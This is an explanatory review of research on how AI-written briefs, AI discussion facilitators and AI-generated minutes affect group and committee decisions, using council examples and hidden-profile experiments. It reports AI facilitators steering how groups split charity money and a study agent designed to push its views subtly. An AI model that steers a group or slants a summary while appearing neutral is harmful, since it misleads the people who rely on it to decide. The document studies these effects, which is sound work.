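### Human and AI drafters

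Human drafters have preferences, so it would be unfair to compare an AI drafter with a perfectly neutral human. Plott and Levine had a favourite fleet, and Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent wants a larger budget. A council officer who has worked with the care company for years may also prefer renewal, and may leave out page 212 for that reason. A language model has no job to protect in the home care department. AI and human drafting may differ in how neutral the draft appears, who is accountable for it, and how many other organisations use the same drafter.

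#### Apparent neutrality

AI drafts can look more impartial than human ones. In the Habermas Machine experiments, 155 outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the AI's to express the writer's own opinion. The raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view, although the article's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

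Some of this trust may rest on a misunderstanding. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants may see the system as objective because they don't realise how much depends on design choices, such as the method of ranking. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* treats perceived neutrality as both a strength and a risk. The original experiments didn't test whether explaining those choices would change people's ratings.

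*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups of people and AI agents that worked towards a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed to be AI, though this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large part of the group. In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, participants endorsed group statements they knew an algorithm had written. The difference may be that a mediator's text is presented as the whole group's view, while a partner's wording is one more suggestion.

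A known bias can be easier to deal with than an unknown one. Lupia (1992) examined how voters who are unsure what an agenda setter wants can use cues, such as a credible endorsement, to work out whether a proposal suits them. If the head of transport drafts a paper on road spending, members can guess which way it leans and allow for that. They have no such cue when a model writes the draft, though they could ask whether both the care company and the clients' families consider it accurate.

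#### Accountability

A committee can ask an officer why the brief omits the in-house option, and the officer's reputation suffers if the answer is poor. If the model dropped the option and the officer never read page 212, the officer is still responsible but has no explanation to give. The model will generate one on request, but that explanation is written afterwards and may not describe what caused the omission. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* makes a good case that people should be able to trace a statement to its sources and contest it. But this is still an argument, because these experiments don't measure whether having to answer for a draft makes a human drafter fairer than a machine.

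#### One model in many organisations

There is stronger evidence that models have shared or consistent tendencies. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models shifted the positions expressed in social media posts in particular directions when drafting or improving them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that underrepresentation of minority opinions was common across its 18 models, so a council can't rely on switching suppliers to fix it. After editing, AI-assisted texts are also more alike than texts people write alone.

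In the road safety example, suppose 100 councils have the same preferences and the same cost of amending. If their officers write drafts that vary evenly between £40,000 and £60,000, the grants will average about £50,000. If the officers all use a model that tends to write £58,000, every committee will approve that figure without seeing anything odd in it, and together they will spend £800,000 more than their median members wanted.

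Human drafters can also write similar drafts, because officers copy templates, attend the same courses and hire the same consultants. To find out how much AI adds to this similarity, researchers would need to compare decisions across many organisations before and after they adopted a common model. The experiments so far have measured similarity between drafts, so any similarity between decisions is inferred.

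## What happens when a group discusses with an AI summary in front of it

By the time the home care committee meets, the brief may already have shifted each member's opinion a little. Discussion could reverse this if, say, the member whose mother uses the service brings up the missed visits. But decades of experiments show that groups are bad at sharing facts that only one member knows.

### Hidden profiles and common knowledge

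In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave each member only some of the facts, so that weaker candidates looked better to the individual members. Most of these groups picked a weaker candidate, although the four members still had all the facts between them. Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the group can find the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold.

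Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a hidden profile task in which three people choose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate is rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone sees the ratings for four attributes, and each member also sees the ratings for two that the others don't. The table counts the exceptional ratings.

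| Who sees the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Member 3 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, so prefers A. Counting the same way, Member 2 prefers B and Member 3 prefers C. They can be sure that A is best only by combining what they all know.

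A fact that everyone in a group knows is more likely to come up than one that only one member knows, partly because more people can mention it. Suppose each member of a nine-person committee has a 20 per cent chance of bringing up any fact they know. A fact known to only one member has a 20 per cent chance of coming up, while one known to all nine has a 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent, chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and to trust a fact more when someone else in the room can confirm it. For *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues filmed teams of German students choosing an airline pilot. Teams without AI mentioned 58 per cent of the facts that all members had, but only 39 per cent of those that one member had.

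Facts that more members know also weigh more in the decision. Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie named this pattern in *The Common Knowledge Effect* (1993). Groups of three estimated students' grades in a psychology course from a few details about each student. The more members who knew a detail beforehand, the more it affected the group's estimate. Much of this effect arose before anyone spoke, because a detail that all three knew had already influenced three opinions instead of one.

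### What a brief makes common knowledge

A brief gives all nine committee members facts that only one of them, or none, knew before. By the time the meeting starts, the £400,000 saving has already influenced all nine opinions, and any member can bring it up. But only the member whose mother uses the service can describe the missed visits.

Making facts common knowledge can help a great deal. If everyone had a sheet with all ten attributes of the three professors, the group could choose the best one by counting. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 24 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups were much more likely to choose well when every member had all the facts from the start.

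A brief can also create the problem by leaving attributes out. If it covered only the four attributes in the table's top row, it would show two exceptional ratings for C and one each for A and B. A committee that relied on it would start the meeting with the same wrong favourite, even though every rating in the brief was correct.

Discussion can correct a brief only with facts that somebody in the room knows. Someone can raise the missed visits, but nobody can raise the consultant's range or the in-house option if neither the officer nor any member has read the forecast or page 212. In a hidden-profile experiment, the members always have all the facts between them, so these experiments give discussion a better chance of correcting a brief than many real meetings do.

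### When a shared draft makes a group more accurate

A group's estimate can be much better than its members' estimates because their errors partly cancel out, but an error in a brief that everyone reads doesn't cancel out. A simple model shows how accurate the brief has to be to make up for this.

Suppose five members each estimate the saving from renewal. Each is typically wrong by £100,000, and their errors are independent. In units of £10,000, the typical error σ is 10. If the group settles on the average of its *n* members' estimates, its mean squared error is σ²/*n* = 100 ÷ 5 = 20. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the group is typically wrong by about £45,000.

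Now give all five the same draft, containing a figure that is wrong by δ. Each member gives it a weight *w*:

member's new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × draft's figure

Averaging over the members gives the group's error:

group's error = (1 − *w*) × average of the members' own errors + *w* × δ

The members' own errors still partly cancel, but δ stays at full size because everyone took it from the same page. Squaring this and averaging over the errors the members might have made gives:

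mean squared error = (1 − *w*)²σ²/*n* + *w*²δ²

A weight of 0.4 is close to the 0.44 that the pathology experts gave the AI's estimate. The results for five members are:

| Draft | Mean squared error | Group's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 20 | £45,000 |
| Exactly right | 7.2 | £27,000 |
| Wrong by £89,000 | 20 | £45,000 |
| Wrong by £150,000 | 43.2 | £66,000 |

The draft stops helping when its error reaches σ × √((2 − *w*) ÷ (*w* × *n*)), which is 8.9 here, or £89,000. To help, the draft therefore has to be somewhat more accurate than a typical member. Larger groups need a better draft because they lose more when members stop making independent errors. The break-even error is £200,000 for one person and £67,000 for a committee of nine.

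A draft that is wrong by £150,000 would improve each member's own estimate on average and still make the group of five less accurate. Members can't avoid this just by each giving the draft a sensible weight. Under the standard formula for combining two estimates, someone with a typical error of £100,000 should give this draft a weight of 0.31. If all five do so, the group's mean squared error is 31, which is better than the 43.2 at a weight of 0.4 but worse than the 20 they would have had without the draft. The best weight for the group as a whole is only about 0.08. The harm comes from everyone reading the same draft. If the members instead read five separate drafts with independent errors of the same size, each with a weight of 0.4, the mean squared error would be 14.4.

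The model assumes that members' errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, that everyone gives the draft the same weight however odd it looks, and that the group simply averages its members' estimates. Real committees break all these assumptions. Suppose all five members have read the same gloomy newspaper story and guess £100,000 too low on average, in addition to their individual errors. Their mean squared error without a draft is then 120. A draft that is £150,000 too high cancels their shared error and reduces the mean squared error to 7.2. If the members are instead £100,000 too high on average, the same draft raises it from 120 to 151.

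The model also leaves out discussion. If a member knows that the consultant gave a range and persuades the others to cut the draft's weight to 0.1, even the draft that is wrong by £150,000 helps slightly, with a mean squared error of 18.5. A draft's effect therefore depends largely on whether discussion makes a group rely less on it, and only experiments with groups can test that.

### Steering in a real allocation of money

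An AI facilitator is a language model that takes part in a discussion by summarising it, asking questions or prompting quiet members. Like a brief, its summaries reach the whole group at once, but they arrive during the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how such a facilitator affects a group's decision about real money.

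Groups of three people divided a budget among charities in three rounds, with three different charities in each round. In each round, the members privately chose a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately chose a final split. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final splits, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared three models given a one-sentence instruction to help the group agree. The second had 675 participants in 225 groups and used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group had three rounds in random order: one with a summarising facilitator, one with a facilitator that asked questions when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement, and one without AI. Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

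Neither the AI summariser nor the AI questioner significantly increased consensus. On a 100-point scale of agreement, discussion raised the average score by 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. Neither had much room to increase agreement, since at least half of the discussions without AI ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators seemed to change what some groups agreed on. The Global Fund for Women received a share 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser than without AI, and 5.5 points lower with the questioner. These differences are sizeable given that the average share in a round was 33.3 per cent. Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering, meaning a shift in the group's decision that the AI's contributions cause, intended or not. The charity still received $838 across the two experiments, slightly more than the $800 it would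 have had from an equal split.

#### Restating outlying proposals

The researchers read the transcripts for an explanation and noticed that the facilitators often repeated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. When a facilitator repeated a number in a recap, it could become an anchor for the whole group, even if one person had only typed it in passing.

In one discussion from the first experiment, a participant suggested giving 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to housing for orphans. Another had given each animal charity 50 per cent and the orphans nothing, but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits, then asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50, 50 and nothing. Everyone agreed in under three minutes. It's hard to call this manipulation, because the participant who had suggested 40, 40 and 20 had already offered to move to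 50, and Gemini twice gave the group a chance to argue for the orphans. But Gemini turned the most extreme split into a formal proposal.

In another discussion, GPT-5 mini misread the view of a participant who wanted 20 per cent for a rainforest charity and 40 per cent each for a children's charity and aid to Sudan. The participant wrote "40-40-20", which wasn't the order the model had asked for, but added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The model still counted 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. It averaged these figures with the other members' and announced a combined proposal of 21 per cent for the rainforest, 34 for the children and 45 for Sudan. The correct averages were about 14, 34 and 52. Time ran out four seconds after the announcement, so nobody could object in the chat, though the members still chose their final splits themselves.

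#### Preferring the facilitator

Participants preferred an AI facilitator to none. Many said it organised the discussion or made sure everyone was heard. But when asked after each round whether they had felt heard, they gave average scores of 4.4 out of 5 with either AI facilitator and 4.5 without. Messages were no more evenly split between members with AI, and participants wrote slightly fewer, 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They also write that participants trusted the process more when the AI was steering them, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

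### How far the steering result can be trusted

The researchers planned the experiments to measure consensus, and they call the steering analysis exploratory. It compared nine charities across two facilitators, and with 18 comparisons, one would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The result for the Global Fund for Women would still survive a strict correction for 18 comparisons, because its reported p-value was below 0.001.

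A bigger concern is that the analysis compares different groups. Each group discussed each charity only once, so the groups that discussed the Global Fund for Women with the summariser were not the ones that discussed it without AI. There were roughly 75 groups in each condition, and the analysis compares their final splits rather than the change from members' opening splits. If the groups without AI happened to include more people who liked the charity, or to compare it with less popular alternatives, the result would look like steering. Members also tend to agree after a discussion, so three final splits from one group contain little more information than one. A test that treated them as independent would overstate how certain the difference is.

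The explanation that recaps steer groups by repeating unusual proposals is weaker still, because the summariser should then have caused the larger shift, but the questioner did. The questioner sometimes repeated members' ideas too, as when it asked a group what it thought of one member's wish to prioritise "women and the forest". Asking for reasons may also count against a charity whose work is harder to describe. A participant in a round without AI called the women's charity "too vague for me" and wondered what the money would pay for. This is a guess, but researchers could test it and the effect of repetition by having one facilitator repeat every proposal and another repeat none.

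Neither experiment had a human facilitator. A person who recaps a discussion also decides which numbers to repeat, and may steer the group just as much as an AI does. Groups with Gemini in the first experiment also gave a larger share to an animal charity than groups without AI did. The groups without AI must have come from the second experiment, because every group in the first had one.

This is fairly good evidence that adding an AI facilitator can change how a group spends its money even when a measure of agreement shows nothing unusual. It is poor evidence that summarising caused the change, and it doesn't show that AI facilitators push groups in any consistent direction.

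### Sharing more facts and making better decisions

A charity split has no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether the AI improved or worsened decisions. Hidden-profile experiments can show this because the researchers decide in advance which option is best.

Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each group had ten minutes, and its members had 30 facts between them. Some groups had no help, some saw a one-time message asking everyone to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities. Both were supposed to make sure everyone spoke and keep a "scoreboard" of the pros and cons.

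The scoreboard is the closest thing in these experiments to a running summary, but it came with a lot of prompting from GPT-4o. The model sent about seven messages per discussion, averaging 79 words, and addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of them. Human facilitators' messages averaged nine words, and 25 per cent addressed someone by name. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without help.

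Córdova and colleagues used OpenAI's later model GPT-5 with 138 groups of three. After each new message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It sent the highest-scoring message if the score was above 70 out of 100. Some groups shared one AI facilitator, whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private one. With a shared facilitator, groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Private facilitators made no significant difference to this number, but they roughly halved how often members repeated facts that everyone already knew.

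In the experiment by Zercher and colleagues, 81 student teams talked face to face, with a GPT-3.5 chatbot called Alex on a laptop. Alex had its own facts and recommended a candidate, so it wasn't a facilitator. In some teams it had all 40 facts about the pilots. In others it replaced a third member and had only that member's facts. The teams mentioned more private facts with either version of Alex.

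AI therefore usually brought more information into the discussion. Decisions improved in only some of the experiments:

| Experiment | What the AI knew | What the AI did | Right choice without AI | Right choice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | No facts about the options | Prompted members and listed pros and cons | 31% | 23% |
| Córdova and colleagues | Which member held which kind of fact, but no ratings | Summarised, nudged and argued against early agreement | 32.6% | 56.5% |
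| Zercher and colleagues, fully informed AI | Every fact | Recommended the best candidate | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Zercher and colleagues, partly informed AI | One member's share of the facts | Recommended a weaker candidate | 28.0% | 28.6% |

The fall from 31 to 23 per cent was not statistically significant. With 70 groups in each condition, the true effect of GPT-4o could plausibly be anywhere from 23 points worse to 6 points better. The 24-point rise in the professor experiment is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 7 to 41 points when the shared and private facilitators are combined. But the two ranges hardly overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

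### Why the results differ

#### What the AI knew

The fully informed Alex could name the best pilot, and about four-fifths of the teams followed its advice. This result is more about good advice than about discussion, but it does suggest that a brief from a model that has read the whole file can help a committee whose members each know only part of it make the right decision, provided that the brief reaches the right conclusion.

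Most teams with the partly informed Alex rejected its incorrect recommendation. They discussed its facts at length but got little from them. All eight teams that chose correctly had a member who preferred the right pilot beforehand. Zercher and colleagues suspect that people distrusted facts from the AI that nobody else could confirm. These results don't show that an incomplete brief is harmless. Teams without AI did barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a misleading assistant could hardly have made them worse.

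GPT-5 was not given the professors' ratings, and Córdova and colleagues regard this as an important strength because groups may not want to give an AI confidential information. But the shared facilitator's instructions did list which attributes each member had private ratings for, so the model could detect that nobody had mentioned teaching and identify Member 1 as the person to ask. A model that summarises a council meeting has no such list, so somebody would have to tell it that, for example, one councillor's mother uses the service.

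#### What the AI did

GPT-5's summaries also suited the task unusually well. The instructions gave it a format with a running count of each candidate's exceptional ratings, and the candidate with the most was by definition the best. A group that got all the facts into the summary could see from the counts which candidate to choose. No such rule exists for home care, where members disagree about how many missed visits a saving of £400,000 would justify.

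GPT-5 did more than write summaries. Nearly every participant in the AI groups saw at least one summary. With the shared facilitator, 76 per cent also saw a devil's advocate message and 59 per cent saw a nudge. With private facilitators, the figures were 56 and 22 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three kinds of message. This matters for committees because a brief provides a summary but no message arguing for the runner-up when members agree too hastily.

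#### Where the members started

In the city experiment, all five members began with the same wrong favourite. In the professor experiment, each member preferred a different candidate, so somebody always favoured the right one and the group had to discuss its disagreement.

Starting with a common favourite seems to make new facts less useful. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63 per cent of groups with GPT-4o and 60 per cent of groups without help. So the extra facts barely changed how often the best city had the best total, and most groups where it did must have chosen another city. Facts about the initial favourite were also 86 per cent more strongly associated with the decision than facts about the best city.

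A brief that leans towards renewal puts the home care committee in much the same position, because all nine members arrive favouring the same option. Someone may well mention the missed visits, but the city experiment suggests that this might not be enough.

#### How the researchers counted success

A group in the professor experiment succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, while in the city experiment a majority was enough. The AI groups in the professor experiment had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, so some of their improvement may have come from persuading the last member to go along with the others.

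The results give some support for this. In 11 of the AI groups, no member had enough information by the end of the discussion to put A ahead, yet 6 of these groups unanimously chose A. Only 1 of 8 such groups did so without AI. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the AI groups also did better when all three members had enough information to identify A (74 per cent against 60 per cent without AI). Comparing how often unanimous groups were right with and without AI would help to show whether groups judged better or agreed more readily. The difference matters to a council because pressure to agree helps only when the majority is right.

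Newer models may also explain part of the gap, since GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did get members to share more facts, and a better summary can't make a group weigh those facts properly. The details of the tasks probably matter more than the model.

### Reading alone and discussing together

In most of these experiments the AI's text arrived while the group was talking, so members could question it together, whereas a committee member reads the brief alone the night before. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, tested a similar difference between shared and private access to an AI. Eighteen pairs discussed problems over video calls with a voice agent called Lisa, which the researchers had designed to push its own views subtly. In one arrangement Lisa was present at the virtual table with the pair. In another, each person had to consult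 it in a private room and then report back.

At the table, people openly challenged Lisa, the AI, and looked out for each other. One participant noticed that Lisa kept taking their side, worried that their partner felt crowded out, and began to support the partner's ideas. In the private rooms, people rarely disagreed with Lisa. They asked a specific question, accepted an answer that seemed to fit their own view, and brought back the points that helped their case. One pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences, then came back from their separate rooms and talked about trade. Participants' ratings of how much the AI had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the arrangements.

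This small, mostly qualitative study didn't measure the quality of the decisions. It suggests that a member who has absorbed the brief's argument at home may present it to the committee as their own, which makes it harder for others to challenge as the model's claim. But committee members all read the same brief and can look at it together, whereas each participant in a private room heard something different.

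### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly given some groups an AI-drafted brief before a meeting and then measured what they decided. Conclusions about committees therefore have to draw on both experiments with people who read AI summaries on their own and experiments with groups that had AI in the discussion. The Habermas Machine gave groups an AI-written statement, but their members never talked to one another.

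A few experiments come close to testing group discussion with an AI summary. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people to watch an irrelevant video, reflect on a policy without help or reflect on it with an AI before they discussed the policy in groups of three. People used the AI before the discussion, when they might otherwise read a summary, but it helped them examine their own views and did not give the group a common text. The study also measured attitudes, whereas a committee has to reach a decision. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) had 28 people read a message from an AI agent before their meetings, and examined participation and meeting quality.

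In a direct test, many groups would receive the same file, and each member would also know something that isn't in it. Some groups would get a brief written by a model, some a brief written by an officer, and others a model's brief with one important fact removed. Members would vote privately after reading and again after the discussion. The first vote would show how far the brief had shifted each member's view, and comparing it with the second would show whether discussion had corrected or reinforced that shift.

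Such an experiment would need many participants because each group provides only one decision. Researchers would need about 385 groups for each version of the brief to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often groups choose the better option. Comparing just two versions with committees of nine would take nearly 7,000 people. Groups of three would reduce that to about 2,300, but each group would have fewer members with something to add to the brief.

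## How AI-written minutes affect the next decision

Suppose a committee renewed a home care contract a year ago and now has to decide whether to extend it. Three of the nine members are new, one missed the original meeting, and the rest remember it roughly. They all have the AI-written minutes, which read, "The committee noted a forecast saving of £400,000 and agreed to renew." At that meeting, a member whose mother uses the service spent five minutes describing missed visits, but the AI left that out. The new members can't tell from the minutes that anyone raised the subject.

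AI systems also work from minutes. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial design for car engineers, uses a language model to turn recordings into minutes and saves the corrected version in a database. A chatbot searches the database to answer questions, such as how a project is going, and displays the documents behind each answer. Users can check the answer against the minutes, but they would need the recording and a lot of time to check the minutes against the conversation.

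### From transcript to action items

Commercial notetakers offer quick summaries and to-do lists, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026). Asthana and colleagues explain how their own two recaps worked. To make the list of highlights, one model marked each remark in the transcript that looked like a key point or an action item. A second model rewrote the marked remarks so that they made sense on their own. For example, "I will finish this by Friday" became "Serena will finish the slides by Friday". The second model could use unmarked remarks only as context for rewriting the marked ones.

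For the structured minutes, the software divided the transcript into topics, wrote a note for every eight remarks and gave each topic a title. Readers could click through from a title to the notes and then to the transcript.

The seven users tried both recaps on their own recent meetings. Six found some of the highlights irrelevant to them. Some also found that the highlights left out the reasons behind decisions. One user's team had debated at length before choosing the smaller of two datasets, and the highlights contained "No notes about any of that discussion". The structured minutes explained decisions better, but none of the seven would have used them to confirm decisions with colleagues, probably because they were too long. People preferred to send the highlights, so the version without the reasons was the most likely to become the group's record.

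Users had trouble filling gaps in the highlights. Four added a missing item, but three of them had to reread the transcript to think of one. Six users were comfortable adding or editing items even when they didn't clearly remember the meeting, so some corrections may introduce new mistakes.

This was a small study with models far weaker than today's. But leaving out reasons can also be a design choice, as in the newer system by Kirstein and colleagues, which ranks decisions above background. It can also tailor a summary to the reader's role and goals, which several of the Microsoft users wanted. On a committee, this could mean that each member arrives with a different account of the same meeting.

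Recent AI notetakers also still leave out speakers' uncertainty. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one of the 30 clinicians interviewed complained that they had said "possibly this" and the note recorded it as definite. A user's settings can make omissions worse. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about their users. When the stored facts included a preference for short answers, three of the models gave no sign that anything was missing in 78 to 93 per cent of the cases where they left out important information. The study tested answers to questions, not minutes, but an officer who once asked an assistant to keep things short could get minutes with the same problem.

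### Five facts against three

Suppose the committee considering Mill Lane compares the closure with a staffed crossing, runs out of time and postpones the vote for a month. Eight facts came up in the discussion, and the minutes include five of them:

| Fact | Favours | In the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 15 respondents who live on the lane oppose the closure | Crossing | Yes |
| The head teacher prefers a crossing | Crossing | Yes |
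| 28 supporters of the closure want exemptions that it doesn't include | Crossing | No |
| Carers could still drive to their clients on the lane | Crossing | No |
| The crossing could open this term, the closure only next year | Crossing | No |
| 70 of the 100 respondents support the closure | Closure | Yes |
| The closure would reduce fumes at the school gate | Closure | Yes |
| The closure would cost less to run | Closure | Yes |

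If every fact counts equally, the facts raised in the meeting favored the crossing five to three. The minutes are true in every line but leave out three of the five facts in its favor, so in them the crossing is behind three to two.

This can happen without any bias. There are 56 ways to choose five facts out of eight, and 10 of them keep all three facts in favour of the closure. Minutes that picked five facts at random would therefore reverse the balance 18 per cent of the time. A consistent slant makes a reversal more likely. If *p* is the chance that a fact in favour of the crossing gets into the minutes, and *q* is the chance for a fact in favour of the closure, then:

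crossing's average lead in the minutes = 5*p* − 3*q*

The closure does better on average when *q* is more than 5/3 of *p*, for example when *q* is 90 per cent and *p* is 50 per cent.

Discussion can remove most of the crossing's lead before anyone writes the minutes. Suppose everyone on the committee knows the three facts for the closure, but each of the five facts for the crossing is known to only one member. In teams without AI, Zercher and colleagues found that 39 per cent of facts known to one member came up in discussion, compared with 58 per cent of facts known to all. At those rates, the committee would hear an average of 1.95 facts for the crossing and 1.74 for the closure, so the crossing's lead would shrink from 2 facts to about 0.2.

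Some facts matter more than others. If the council had a legal duty to keep the lane open for carers, that duty could outweigh everything else in the table, and minutes that recorded it and little else might be better than a balanced selection.

### How AI agents decide from a short record

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested how the choice of retained facts affects an AI's decision. Their benchmark, CrossProfile, has 60 decisions, such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. Each goes through the same steps:

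1. Four AI agents receive 12 facts about three options. Five facts support the best option, three favour a competitor and four are irrelevant.
2. The researchers vary who knows what. Either all four agents know the supporting facts or only one agent knows each, and the same goes for the misleading and the irrelevant facts. This gives eight versions of each decision, all with the same wording.
3. In a scripted discussion, the agents state everything they know.
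4. A "memory policy" shortens the discussion to fit a limit, in the main test 60 per cent of the length of the full list of facts.
5. The same model, starting afresh, sees only the task, the options and this short memory, and chooses an option.

The misleading facts are true and relevant. In the scanner example, the competitor has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A memory that keeps only the first fact makes the competitor look better than it is.

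The table shows how often two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, chose the best option:

| What went into the memory | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary of the evidence | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Facts in the order agents first mentioned them | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Facts in random order | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Facts that the fewest agents had stated first | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Facts relevant to the decision first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
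| Every fact, with no limit | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| Nothing | 42.2% | 30.6% |

On average, putting the rarest facts first looks no better than choosing at random, but the results varied widely depending on which facts everyone knew. When only one agent knew each supporting fact and everyone knew the misleading ones, as in a hidden profile, rarest-first memories led to the right choice 90 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 31 per cent for memories in order of first mention. When everyone knew the supporting facts and only one agent knew each misleading fact, rarest-first memories led to the right choice 18 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 96 per cent for memories in order of first mention.

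Keeping the relevant facts was a safer rule on average. But in the classic hidden profile (with the irrelevant facts also known to one agent each), it scored 20 to 32 points lower than rarest-first because it kept the misleading facts that rarest-first left out. Even a perfect filter for relevance had this problem.

The balance of the retained facts explained most of these differences. The models chose the best option 10 to 14 per cent of the time when it was behind by two facts in the memory, 76 per cent when it was ahead by two, and 96 per cent when it was ahead by four or more. Once the researchers took this balance into account, the policy used to select the facts made no detectable difference.

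That analysis covered only the policies that copied whole facts, and minutes are more like the written summaries. The model that wrote these summaries was told to keep all evidence, doubts and disagreements. With Qwen, the summaries led to the right choice 91 per cent of the time when everyone knew the supporting facts and only one agent knew each misleading fact, but only 56 per cent in the classic hidden profile. The summaries don't seem to be the main cause of that drop, because Qwen scored just 54 per cent in the hidden profile even when it had every fact.

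#### Labels showing who stated each fact

Part of the explanation is that each line in the full list began with labels for the agents who had stated that fact, and the deciding model gave more weight to facts with more labels. Removing the labels in the classic hidden profile raised accuracy by 13 points for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 24 for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (from 73 to 97 per cent). Shuffling the labels among the facts raised it by 13 points for both Llama and Qwen. This resembles the common-knowledge effect, except that it arises after the discussion, when someone reads the record.

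The labels sometimes helped. Removing them lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when every agent knew the supporting facts and only one knew each misleading fact. It would have been sensible to trust the shared facts more if the agents had discovered them independently, but the researchers had given the same facts to every agent.

If members have all read the same brief and the minutes record that "several members noted the £400,000 saving", a later reader may take this as confirmation of the figure, although every member got it from the same page. Recording that the figure came from a consultant's forecast would probably be more useful than leaving out names, which would make it harder to ask a member what they meant.

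#### What the experiment leaves open

No people took part in these experiments, and most of the results come from two models, Llama and Qwen, that are very small by current standards. With rarest-first memories, the performance of two larger DeepSeek models also depended on who knew the misleading facts. Who knew the supporting facts mattered less to them than to Llama and Qwen, though that comparison covered half of the decisions. A committee may also weigh facts very differently from a model that has only a short list to go on.

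The scripted discussions guaranteed that every fact came up. When Imel and colleagues let agents discuss other hidden-profile tasks freely, most of the useful evidence never came up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only about 2 per cent of their private facts in full. The deciding model was then less accurate with the complete transcript (26 per cent) than with no notes (36 per cent), so better minutes would hardly have helped. Telling agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript by 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen.

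### Forgetting what the minutes leave out

Even members who attended the meeting may struggle to fill gaps in the minutes from memory, because remembering some facts can make related ones harder to recall. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. For example, someone who learns a list of fruits and clothes and then practises recalling "apple" may later have more trouble recalling "banana" than "shirt".

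In *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007), Cuc, Koppel and Hirst had pairs of people learn the same material. One person then practised recalling part of it aloud while the other listened. Afterwards, the listeners, like the speakers, had trouble recalling related material that the speaker hadn't mentioned, probably because they had silently recalled the material along with the speaker. This effect, called socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting, also occurs in free-flowing conversation, according to the review *Memory's Malleability*. A group that hears a selective account can therefore forget the same things.

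In *Memory Accessibility and Medical Decision-Making for Significant Others*, Coman, Coman and Hirst (2013) tested whether such forgetting affects decisions. Forty-eight students learned the advantages and disadvantages of four treatments for an invented disease. They then read a pamphlet that mentioned only some of the facts about each of two treatments. Next, they read about Laura, a fictional friend with the disease, and chose a treatment for her. None of the facts in the pamphlet applied to Laura. For example, the pamphlet might mention that people allergic to aspirin could take a drug but leave out a warning about kidney problems, which Laura had.

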